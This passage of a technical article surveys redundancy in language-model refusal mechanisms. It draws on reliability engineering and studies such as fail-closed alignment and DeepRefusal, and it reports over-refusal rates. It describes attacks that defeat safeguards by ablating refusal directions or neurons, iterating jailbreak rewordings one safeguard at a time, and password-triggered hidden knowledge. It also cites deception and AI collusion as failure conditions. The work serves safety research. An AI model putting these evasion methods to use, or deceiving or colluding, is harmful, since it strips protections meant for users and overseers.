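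Results were weaker on a more realistic test with Gemma 2 2B and WMDP. The method made the model more resistant to relearning but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect the model needed more repair, because they distilled on data equal to only 0.015% of its original pretraining corpus.

### Spare knowledge and spare inhibitors

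Redundancy in the knowledge makes unlearning harder, while redundancy in the inhibitors makes it more robust. Suppose again that the model answers when its score exceeds 3, that each store of knowledge adds 4, and that each inhibitor subtracts 3:

| Stores | Inhibitors | Score | Score after one inhibitor fails | Does the answer return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 | No |
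| 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Yes |

A second inhibitor protects against the loss of the first, but a second store of knowledge cancels that benefit. The best combination for a developer is therefore few stores and many inhibitors. Methods that confine knowledge to one known place during training, such as gradient routing and selective gradient masking, aim for few stores, while Layered Unlearning aims for many inhibitors.

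Removing knowledge from a model and hiding it more securely can require opposite kinds of training. Yang and colleagues penalise the inhibitors that hide knowledge, so that training has to weaken the knowledge itself, while Qian and colleagues create more inhibitors. Both approaches reduced relearning because ordinary unlearning seems to depend too much on one shared inhibitor. A developer can't simply apply both at once, since the penalty would discourage the inhibitors that Qian and colleagues' method needs.

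Extra inhibitors also help only if relearning doesn't switch them all off. In Layered RMU, someone with facts from fold A can restore the other folds too. A random sample of the whole forget set would include some of A, so retraining on it would probably undo most of the protection. If training could give every fact its own inhibitor, retraining on some facts would leave the others hidden, and the model would pass Deeb and Roger's test with all its knowledge still in the weights. Roger describes a similar risk in which a model appears to have forgotten hazardous information but produces it, without any retraining, when a prompt contains a secret password.

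## When duplicate safeguards fail together

A second inhibitor adds little if whatever switches off the first also switches off the second. The same is true of any safety feature with several sources, because the value of having more than one depends on how often they fail together. Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1950s, and much of what they found applies to duplicate safeguards in or around a neural network.

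### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine can be more reliable than its parts. His machines consist of simple components that pass on yes-or-no signals, and each component gives the wrong output with probability ε, independently of the others. In a long chain of components, errors build up until the output is no better than a coin toss.

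Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a circuit and feed their outputs into a majority component, which passes on the answer that at least two copies give. If each copy is wrong with probability η, the majority component is wrong with probability

$$\eta^* = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3\eta^2 - 2\eta^3)$$

The expression 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong, and ε appears because the majority component can also fail. If ε is 1% and η is 10%, the output is wrong 3.7% of the time. A second round of copying and voting lowers this to 1.4%, and further rounds lower it to about 1.03% but no further.

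Voting works only if ε, the rate at which components fail, is below 1/6. Above that limit, repeated rounds of voting drive the error rate towards 50%. Von Neumann's method for making any circuit reliable has a stricter limit of about 0.73%, and it roughly triples the number of components for every step in the computation. A design that needs fewer components carries each signal on a bundle of parallel lines and counts it as a "yes" when at least 93% of the lines are active. With components that fail 0.5% of the time, bundles of 1,000 lines malfunction in about 3% of operations, and bundles of 10,000 lines in fewer than one in a billion.

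These results assume that the copies fail independently. If their errors may be related, von Neumann's formula only limits the output's error rate to at most ε + 3η. In the example, that limit is 31%, which is higher than the error rate of a single copy. The bundle design therefore shuffles the lines between steps, so that errors with a common origin don't reach the same majority component together again. Ordinary neural network training doesn't include a shuffling step like this.

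### Misses, false alarms and votes

Suppose three safeguards check every request, and a model refuses if any of them detects harm. Each safeguard misses 10% of harmful requests. If they miss independently, 0.1% of harmful requests (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three.

Now suppose a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as a language that none of them handles well. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several safeguards at once. If p is each safeguard's miss rate and β is the shared fraction, the joint miss rate is approximately

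$$P \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^3$$

The shared cause contributes 1% and the independent misses 0.07%, for a total of about 1.1%. That is eleven times the rate for independent safeguards, even though nine in ten of each safeguard's misses are independent. Adding seven more safeguards with the same weakness would lower the total only to 1%. According to *SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered AI safeguards, a developer cannot meet its target by improving individual layers if the shared failure rate is above that target. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk models for commercial nuclear power plants treat common-cause failures as important contributors to risk.

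Copies also affect false alarms. If each safeguard wrongly fires on 2% of harmless requests, and any one of them can trigger a refusal, the model refuses 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, of harmless requests. Developers can reduce this by requiring two of the three to agree, but the model then misses more harmful requests:

| The model refuses when | Harmful requests missed (independent) | Harmful requests missed (a tenth of misses shared) | Harmless requests refused (independent) |
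|---|---|---|---|
| Its only safeguard fires | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| Any of three fires | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| At least two of three fire | 2.8% | 3.3% | 0.12% |

The 2.8% comes from von Neumann's formula, assuming the voter never fails. Compared with refusing whenever any one safeguard does, the vote cuts false alarms about fiftyfold. However, it lets through 28 times as many harmful requests if misses are independent, and only three times as many with the shared cause.

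Inside a network, the refusal threshold can act as the voting rule. If three sources each add 4 to the refusal score, a threshold of 3 lets any one of them trigger refusal, a threshold of 5 requires two, and a threshold of 9 requires all three.

### A stage that every copy depends on

Von Neumann noted that if a machine's answer comes from a single final component, the machine can't be more reliable than that component. Suppose the three independent safeguards all send their warnings to one stage that produces the refusal, and this stage fails on 1% of harmful requests. The total miss rate is then

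$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001 \approx 1.1\%$$

Even perfect safeguards upstream would only lower this to 1%. A shared first stage, such as the early layers that detect harm, sets the same kind of limit.

Zhao and colleagues' comparison of harmfulness and refusal directions suggests that refusal in chat models may well have a shared final stage. If so, adding another harm detector would help with requests that the existing detectors miss, but it would help against jailbreaks that suppress the refusal signal only if it had its own route to the output. Von Neumann's bundles similarly avoid relying on a single final component by spreading the answer across many lines.

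### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Copying a computer program doesn't protect against mistakes in its design, because identical copies give the same wrong answer to the same input. In N-version programming, several people or teams instead write separate programs from one specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The usual argument for this method depends on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

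*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not filter out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million new cases and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

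The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed together on two of the cases. About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program, and each shared fault examined by then occurred in programs from both universities.

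One shared fault was in the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. The angle between them can be 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those cases. Similar mistakes don't always cause failures on the same cases. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which caused 71 to 206 failures in each, but this fault made several programs fail on the same case only eight times.

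Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one small program. They conclude that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but not that the method is useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, a later replication using AI coding agents, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) reached a similar result. They gave the same specification to five agent systems, which used 23 models and wrote programs in three languages. Forty-eight programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these failed on the same case 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

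When the researchers formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group, but with independent failures it would have been below one. Most of the gain came from outvoting the worst programs, since the worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group only 419 times. Most of the remaining failures probably came from a mistake that agents made in all three languages. They calculated the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

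### Hard cases and shared training

Safeguards can fail together even if nothing connects them, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are blunt and each safeguard misses 5% of those, while 10% are disguised and each safeguard misses 55% of those. Each safeguard still misses 10% overall. If the three fail independently on requests of each kind, the joint miss rate is

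$$0.9 \times 0.05^3 + 0.1 \times 0.55^3 \approx 1.7\%$$

This is 17 times the 0.1% that their average miss rates would suggest, and disguised requests account for about 99% of the joint misses.

Safeguards for AI agents can fail together when they use the same method of detection. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that screen an agent's actions before they run, using 560 actions that should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them, and 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 pattern-matching rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge. But only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

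Yang converts such results into a number of effective layers:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g}$$

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. The two judges were worth about 1.3 layers, and the rules plus a judge about 2.1. Shared difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it, and the data don't show what caused the rest.

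The rules helped only on subjects they covered. They missed 53% of actions involving cloud services and other areas outside their scope. Adding rules for cloud services cut their overall miss rate by about a fifth. But the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed, which shows that a safeguard can become more accurate without making the whole system safer.

Larger panels of models have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors coincide more between models that share characteristics and between more accurate models, so choosing more accurate judges may not make them more independent.

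Two sources of refusal inside one network have even more in common, because they learn from the same examples, start from the same pretrained model and read the same residual stream. If the training data contain no harmful requests in a certain language or disguise, neither source has had an example to learn from. Changing the random seed may not add much variety either, since Chen, Wang and colleagues found nearly the same safety neurons with every seed.

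### Identical and diverse copies

Copies of a hardware part are useful because wear rarely destroys them all at once. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that this reasoning does not automatically apply to faults in software design. A neural network can fail in both ways, since a later edit may damage one source of refusal, and a request may take a form that the training never covered.

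Identical copies of a safeguard respond to the same patterns in the same way, so they protect only against damage to one of them. Diverse safeguards detect harm by different methods. For example, one might respond to the subject of a request and another to the likely consequences of answering it.

| Event | Two identical copies | Two diverse copies |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to one copy | Refusal survives | Refusal survives if the other copy detects the harm |
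| A disguise that defeats one method | Both miss the request | The other copy may detect it |
| A harmless request that sets off one method | Both fire | One fires, which may be enough for a refusal |
| Removal of one direction | Both stop working if they write to it | One may keep working |
| Failure of a stage that both depend on | Refusal stops | Refusal stops |

With no damage, three identical safeguards miss 10% of harmful requests and refuse 2% of harmless ones, the same as a single safeguard. Three independent safeguards that can each trigger refusal miss 0.1% and refuse 5.9%. The differences between the copies therefore cause both the drop in misses and the extra refusals.

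Several diverse safeguards aren't always better than one good one. In experiments, diverse software is more reliable on average than a single version (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, 2000), but a particular single version may still be better. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A developer could weaken protection by giving one excellent safeguard a single vote among several weaker ones. If each safeguard can trigger a refusal by itself, adding a weak one can't increase misses, though it can increase false alarms.

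### Testing for independence

Testing safeguards in pairs can't show how often all of them will fail together. Suppose safeguards A, B and C each miss half of all harmful requests, and A and B miss independently of each other. If C misses exactly when A and B give the same result, all three miss the same request 25% of the time. If C misses exactly when A and B differ, the three never all miss the same request. Every pair looks independent in both cases, but full independence would give 12.5%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) makes this point about groups of language models and recommends measuring how often they all fail at once.

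Measuring how often duplicate safeguards miss the same harmful request can take many tests. To show with 95% confidence that this joint miss rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 representative harmful requests without a single joint miss. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million such requests, again without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that programs fail independently when the required reliability is extremely high.

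### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

Developers also combine whole training methods, hoping that one will work where another fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one in ten if they coincide perfectly.

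Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. Five of the techniques show the main pattern:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.
- AI feedback uses another model's judgements, based on written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.
- Debate has two AI systems argue before a human judge.
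- Representation engineering finds and changes a model's internal representations, such as directions for honesty.

| Could this condition make the technique fail? | Human feedback | AI feedback, weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Deception that emerges early in training | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
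| Collusion between AI systems | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Narrow harmful training that spreads to other behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Judging answers is no easier than producing them | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dangerous generalisation from alignment training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The remaining condition is that developers won't accept the technique's drawbacks. This is not a serious problem for four of the five techniques, and its effect on debate is unclear.

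Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share almost all their weaknesses, largely because all three fine-tune a pretrained model on judgements of its answers. Combining them therefore adds less protection than combining three independent techniques would. Debate and representation engineering share far fewer weaknesses, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them, but both could fail if a model generalises dangerously from its alignment training. The other two techniques, iterated amplification and a proposed non-agentic system called Scientist AI, have fewer of these weaknesses but would cost much more to adopt.

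Dung and Mai call this analysis exploratory. It relies on argument instead of measured failure rates, and two techniques with the same weakness may still fail in different cases. Some entries are also debatable. For example, representation engineering counts as safe from extreme gains in ability on the assumption that researchers can still find the relevant representations in much more capable models.

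### Random faults and deliberate attacks

A miss rate describes a typical mix of requests, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until it works and then reuse that wording. In security, the useful measure is the chance that an attacker succeeds with a given amount of effort. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argue that probability is still the right tool for measuring security and that some basic lessons from reliability carry over.

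Suppose each safeguard misses 10% of an attacker's rewordings, any safeguard can trigger a refusal, and every attempt is a new random wording. What the attacker learns from failed attempts then matters as much as the number of safeguards:

| Safeguards | What the attacker learns | Average attempts needed | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Whether the model complied | 10 | Over 99.9% |
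| Three, independent | Whether the model complied | 1,000 | 10% |
| Three, with a tenth of misses shared | Whether the model complied | 93 | 66% |
| Three, independent | Which safeguards each wording defeats | 30 | 99.8% |

In the last row, the attacker defeats one safeguard, keeps the wording that worked, and changes the rest to defeat the others. The attempts then add up (10 + 10 + 10) instead of multiplying. A 2003 post on the security mailing list Bugtraq makes the same argument about computer systems. It estimates that defeating two different systems takes about twice the effort of defeating one, or somewhat less if their designs have something in common.

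If random damage independently disables each of three sources of refusal with a probability of 10%, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But an attacker who has the model's weights can find the sources and remove them one by one, without searching for a wording that gets past them. This takes three successful removals if the sources are separate, but only one if they write to the same direction or depend on the same later stage.

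## Training a model to hold several independent refusal mechanisms

Once a model refuses the harmful requests in its training data, there is hardly any error left to correct, so ordinary safety training puts little pressure on it to learn a second way of refusing. Several research groups have tried to add that pressure by disabling the mechanism a model relies on and training the model to refuse without it. If the original mechanism still works afterwards, the model has two ways of refusing.

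Some methods disable attention heads, while others disable neurons or directions in the residual stream. The choice matters because a model can have backups at one of these levels but not at another.

### Attention-head dropout

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, began by measuring how much refusal depends on a few heads. They studied four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and between 784 and 1,024 heads each. For every harmful request, they took each head's output O at the last token and measured how far it extends along the refusal direction r, which they found with Arditi and colleagues' method:

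$$s = \frac{|O \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Disabling a moderate number of the highest-scoring heads was enough to make harmful answers much more common. In one example, Llama 3 gave a detailed harmful answer with 50 of its 1,024 heads disabled. In Llama 2, several heads in layers 12 and 16 ranked among the most important for all 50 requests tested. Jailbreak prompts lowered the combined score of the top eight heads, although different jailbreaks weakened different heads.

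The score ignores sign, so a head that writes strongly against refusal ranks as high as one that writes strongly for it. Some of the disabled heads may therefore have opposed refusal. With 50 heads disabled, Qwen never replied that it wasn't sure what the user meant, but with 200 disabled it did so 46% of the time. Someone who counted only harmful answers could mistake these confused replies for refusals.

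To spread refusal across more heads, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the models with attention-head dropout. During training on harmful requests, they switched off each head with a probability of 50%. They kept all heads on for harmless requests, which helps preserve ordinary answers. The safety data was only 256 harmful instructions, with the model's own responses as the target answers.

If any one of n heads can produce a refusal on its own, dropout disables all n with probability 0.5ⁿ, which is 50% for one head, 6% for four and 0.1% for ten. Training error falls as more heads learn to produce refusals.

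However, dropout can also favour an arrangement that is distributed but not redundant. When dropout turns off about half the heads during training, it doubles the output of the rest to keep the expected total the same. Suppose 100 heads each add 0.04 to a refusal score, for a total of 4, and the model refuses when the score exceeds 3. In training, about 50 heads remain on and each adds 0.08, so the total is still about 4 and the model refuses. If someone disables half the heads in the finished model, the other 50 still add only 0.04 each, so the score falls to 2 and the model stops refusing.

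The training seems to have spread refusal across more heads rather than making several heads each sufficient for it. After the training, harmful answers increased much more gradually as the researchers disabled more heads. If each of several heads had been enough on its own, harmful answers should have stayed rare until the last of those heads was disabled.

The models also became much more resistant to jailbreaks. Under four jailbreak methods, the rate of harmful answers fell from 38–100% to 2% or less for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen. Qwen2 improved less and still gave harmful answers 21% of the time under one method and 8% under another. On a test of harmless requests that models often refuse, Llama 2's refusal rate rose from 79% to 81%, while the other three models refused slightly less than before.

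Huang and colleagues chose the heads based on their contributions along one refusal direction, so ablating that direction could still remove all those contributions at once.

### Neurons: freezing, tuning and masking

SafeNeuron (Wang, Liang and colleagues, February 2026) freezes a model's safety neurons during further safety training, so that learning has to happen elsewhere in the model. The frozen neurons still produce refusals, though, which may limit how much the rest of the model learns. SN-Tune, introduced in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), does nearly the opposite and trains only the safety neurons.

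Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Neuron of Failure*, compared both methods with their own, distributed safety alignment. It first estimates how much each MLP neuron supports refusal:

$$S_i = \text{mean}\left[\max\left(0,\; -a_i\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{ref}}}{\partial a_i}\right)\right]$$

Here a_i is the neuron's activation and L_ref is the model's error in producing a refusal. The score estimates how much this error would increase if the neuron's activation were set to zero. It does so by multiplying the activation by the slope of the error, as Yang, Kim and colleagues did in their search for inhibitors. A neuron whose removal would make refusal easier scores zero.

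The method switches off the 8,000 highest-scoring neurons throughout training and switches off each remaining neuron with a probability of 15% at every token. The fixed mask forces the model to refuse using other neurons, and the random dropout discourages it from relying on a new small group. Both apply while the model trains on refusals and on harmless answers, and all neurons are active again after training.

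The researchers then removed important safety neurons from the finished models and gave them 313 harmful requests. These are the numbers of harmful responses in the hardest of their three main removal tests:

| Model | Original | SN-Tune | Ordinary safety training | SafeNeuron | Distributed safety alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 279 | 273 | 245 | 183 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 270 | 258 | 255 | 56 | 18 |
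| Llama-3.2-1B | 210 | 208 | 131 | 114 | 37 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 176 | 166 | 22 | 20 | 7 |
| Phi-4 | 273 | 272 | 128 | 69 | 3 |

Training only the existing safety neurons gave almost no protection against their removal. SafeNeuron helped considerably in some models, but in Llama-3.2-3B it was hardly better than ordinary safety training. With the same neurons removed, Qwen2.5-7B still answered every harmless request in a test and scored slightly higher than before on a set of maths problems, so the low numbers for distributed safety alignment don't come from broken models.

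Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B without any disruption, with only the fixed mask, or with only the dropout gave between 21 and 38 harmful responses. Further training alone therefore accounts for at least 89% of the fall from 279 to 9 with the full method. Combining the mask and the dropout accounts for the rest, which is still a useful gain.

The successive removals are more informative about redundancy. Xie, Shi and colleagues removed the neurons that contributed most to refusal in the trained Qwen2.5-7B, then identified and removed the ones that contributed most after that. The model still refused after both rounds, and different neurons supported refusal each time.

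But when they removed the refusal direction instead, Qwen2.5-7B gave 289 harmful responses out of 313, compared with 299 for the original model. So Qwen2.5-7B has many neurons that can support refusal, but they probably all write to one direction or depend on a later stage that reads it. Llama-3.2-3B did much better in this test, where its harmful responses fell from 133 to 17. The same method can produce different arrangements in different models, and robustness to neuron removal does not predict robustness to direction removal.

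Results for models that accept images were also mixed. With neurons removed, training reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful responses to a set of unsafe images only from 243 to 231. Even with no neurons removed, the trained model gave 182 harmful responses.

### Training without one fixed direction

Disabling a direction avoids the problem of many components writing to the same place. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepRefusal, which finds the refusal direction once before training, then removes it at randomly chosen layers and tokens while the model trains to refuse. Updating the direction during training made the results too unstable. Across four model families and six attacks, DeepRefusal reduced attack success rates (the share of harmful requests for which the model gives a harmful answer) by about 95%.

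If training removes the refusal direction at random layers, the model can easily learn to restore that direction instead of learning a new one. For example, when the direction is removed at layer 10 but not at layer 11, a component in layer 11 can write the signal back along it. Removing the direction at every layer could then still stop the model from refusing.

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) remove refusal directions at every layer and token during training, and add new directions to the list of those to remove as training proceeds. The name comes from engineering, where a system fails closed if a partial failure makes it deny access and fails open if it grants access instead. They argue that ordinary refusal training fails open. Removing one direction raised the attack success rate to between 60% and 92% in four models, even though other research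 had found several refusal directions in such models.

### The fail-closed training loop

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Search the current model for a direction r_k that has a strong effect on refusal when added or removed. The search starts from the difference in means and improves it with Wollschläger and colleagues' optimisation method.
2. Add r_k to the list of directions from earlier rounds, and build a projection that removes everything on the list.
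3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests while the projection is active, and to answer harmless requests as the original model did.

The researchers run ten rounds and keep the version with the lowest attack success rate on 50 harmful requests outside the main test.

Removing several directions at once takes care, because they may overlap. For an activation h = (3, 1, 2) and two directions of length 1, r₁ = (1, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), removing r₁ leaves (0, 1, 2). Removing r₂ from that leaves (−0.48, 0.36, 2), which again has a component along r₁, so the second removal has partly undone the first.

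Coalson and Hong avoid this by first finding a set of perpendicular directions that covers the same space as r₁ to r_k. With these as the columns of a matrix Q_k, the joint projection is

$$\mathrm{MFA}_k(h) = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

where MFA stands for multi-feature ablation. In the example, r₁ and r₂ together cover the first two coordinates, so the projection leaves (0, 0, 2). Nothing remains along either direction or any mixture of the two.

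The first loss trains refusal while this projection is active at every layer and token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} = -\sum_{t} \log f_\theta\big(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\ \mathrm{MFA}_k\big)$$

Here x is a harmful request, y_t is the token at position t of a refusal, y_{<t} is the refusal up to that point, and f_θ is the probability the model gives the next token. The loss is small only if the model assigns high probability to the refusal without any of the listed directions.

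A model could satisfy this loss by refusing everything, so the second loss preserves its answers to harmless requests:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{util}} = \sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\ \Vert\ f_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the trained model f_θ gives every possible next token the same probability as the original model f_θ₀. The projection is off for this loss, since new refusal mechanisms should respond only to harmful requests.

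Training minimises the sum

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{util}}$$

with λ set to 1. In Gemma2-2B, leaving out the second loss reduced compliance with harmless requests to 40.8%. Raising λ to 2 brought compliance to 94.5%, while the attack success rate rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

The data consist of 5,000 harmful requests, 4,500 ordinary instructions and 200 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For nearly all the models, the original model writes the target answers. When the researchers instead trained Gemma2-2B on stock answers, most of them written by a different model, the training worked less well, perhaps because Gemma2-2B learned the other model's style along with its refusals.

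### Removing all ten directions

The joint projection matters because a model can pass every single-removal test even if no source is enough to cause refusal on its own. Suppose three sources each add 2 to the refusal score and the threshold is 3. The model still refuses with any one source removed, since the score is 4, but complies with two removed, since the score drops to 2. Training that disables one source at a time can settle on this arrangement. If training disables all earlier sources together, the new source has to exceed 3 on its own.

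Coalson and Hong tested this in Llama3-8B by comparing their method with a version that disables only the newest direction in each round. They added each of the ten directions to activations on harmless requests to see whether it caused refusals, then removed the directions cumulatively on harmful requests.

| Llama3-8B after ten rounds | All earlier directions disabled | One direction disabled at a time |
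|---|---|---|
| Directions that reduce harmless compliance below 80% when added | 5 | 5 |
| Directions that reduce it below 10% when added | 3 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance with no directions removed | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful compliance with all ten removed | 1% | 97% |

Both models had five directions that could cause many refusals when added to an otherwise intact model. Refusal survived the removal of all ten directions in one model but almost disappeared in the other. Counting the directions that can cause refusal is a poor way to measure redundancy because several of them can fail together.

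The 1% result is strong evidence that Llama3-8B can refuse by some means outside the ten directions, but it does not show that the model has ten independent mechanisms. The last round of training removes the same ten directions, so the test largely repeats a condition under which the model was trained to refuse. The researchers also removed the directions in the order they found them, so later mechanisms had to work without earlier ones, but not the reverse. Layered Unlearning had a similar asymmetry, where protection depended on the order of the stages.

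A harder test is to search the finished model for a new refusal direction and remove that. Coalson and Hong did this with both difference in means and optimisation. The table gives the average attack success rate over the two:

| Model | Original | Latent adversarial training | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 65.0% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 92.5% | 37.5% | 26.8% | 8.5% |
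| Gemma2-2B | 92.0% | 46.8% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | 52.0% | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.0% |

No single direction found by the search stopped most refusals in the fail-closed models. The weakest result was 17%, for the optimised direction in Llama3-8B. This test is better evidence of redundancy than removing the ten training directions, because the new directions were not used in training. An even harder test would remove those ten, search for whatever still sustains refusal, and remove that too.

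Training with disturbed embeddings, which does not aim at redundancy, averaged 5.5% across the four models. Only fail-closed alignment did better, at 2.5%, while latent adversarial training did far worse, at 22.4%. Abbas and colleagues also found that more refusals remained after direction removal in models trained with disturbed embeddings than in models given latent adversarial training. Some methods may therefore make refusal less dependent on one direction without targeting any direction.

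Fail-closed training also made it harder to remove refusal by disabling neurons without making the model considerably less useful. In three of four original models, disabling safety neurons raised the attack success rate to at least 85% while reducing accuracy on ordinary tasks by less than 8%. After the training, accuracy generally had to fall by about 19% before the attack success rate exceeded 85%. In Llama3-8B, the attack success rate reached only 78% even after accuracy fell by almost 25%.

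### Resistance to jailbreaks

Against six prompt-based jailbreaks, fail-closed alignment had the lowest average attack success rate of the methods that Coalson and Hong compared:

| Model | Original | Latent adversarial training | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
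| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| Average | 28.4% | 2.1% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

The advantage over latent adversarial training is 0.44 percentage points and is not statistically significant (p = 0.051). Latent adversarial training did better on Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. The p-value comes from repeatedly resampling the prompts, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs.

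Latent adversarial training therefore protects against these jailbreaks about as well as fail-closed alignment, even though its models are much more vulnerable to direction removal. A model can resist many jailbreaks without spare refusal directions, perhaps because its main mechanism is harder to suppress with a prompt. The clearest advantages of fail-closed alignment are that its models resist direction removal better, are more helpful and take less compute to train. Each update takes about two forward and two backward passes, compared with eleven of each for latent adversarial training.

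The models also remain vulnerable to repeated attempts. In a test that allowed 7,200 variations of each harmful request, the attack success rate fell from 98% to 14% in Llama2-7B and from 82% to 12% in Gemma2-2B, still far above the roughly 1% averages in the table. With latent adversarial training, the rates were 20% and 10%, respectively, so neither method was consistently better.

All the models in the main comparison answer without a separate reasoning phase. Coalson and Hong caution that models trained to reason may refuse through different mechanisms, possibly ones that don't correspond to directions.

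### Over-refusal differs by model

If any one of several mechanisms can trigger refusal, each may add false alarms. The second loss limits this because it penalises false refusals whichever mechanism causes them. Coalson and Hong measured the effect with 50 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The table shows how many the models answered:

| Model | Original | Latent adversarial training | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed alignment |
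|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 72% | 10% | 60% | 46% |
| Llama3-8B | 98% | 60% | 70% | 92% |
| Gemma2-2B | 98% | 76% | 34% | 88% |
| Gemma2-9B | 100% | 74% | 62% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94% | 86% | 72% | 96% |

Over-refusal increased negligibly in Qwen2.5-14B, but Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B refused about a quarter more of these requests than before. The test used only 50 requests, so each one changes the result by two percentage points. The training data also included 200 other requests from the same collection, so over-refusal may be worse on unfamiliar requests.

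On 1,000 ordinary instructions, compliance fell by no more than 1.9 percentage points in any model. Average accuracy on six general tests fell from 63.4% to 62.9%.

Some of the over-refusal seems avoidable. The researchers retrained Gemma2-9B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small added set, equal to about 5% of the total. Average compliance on the two kinds of harmless request rose from 86.1% to 94.4%, with little change in safety. They suggest changing fewer weights may reduce side effects.

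Safety figures alone can mislead. In a later test on Granite-4.1-8B, DeepRefusal reduced the average attack success rate to 0.7%, compared with 1.9% for fail-closed alignment. But the DeepRefusal model answered only 38% of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, while the fail-closed model answered all of them.

### Attacks that weaken every direction

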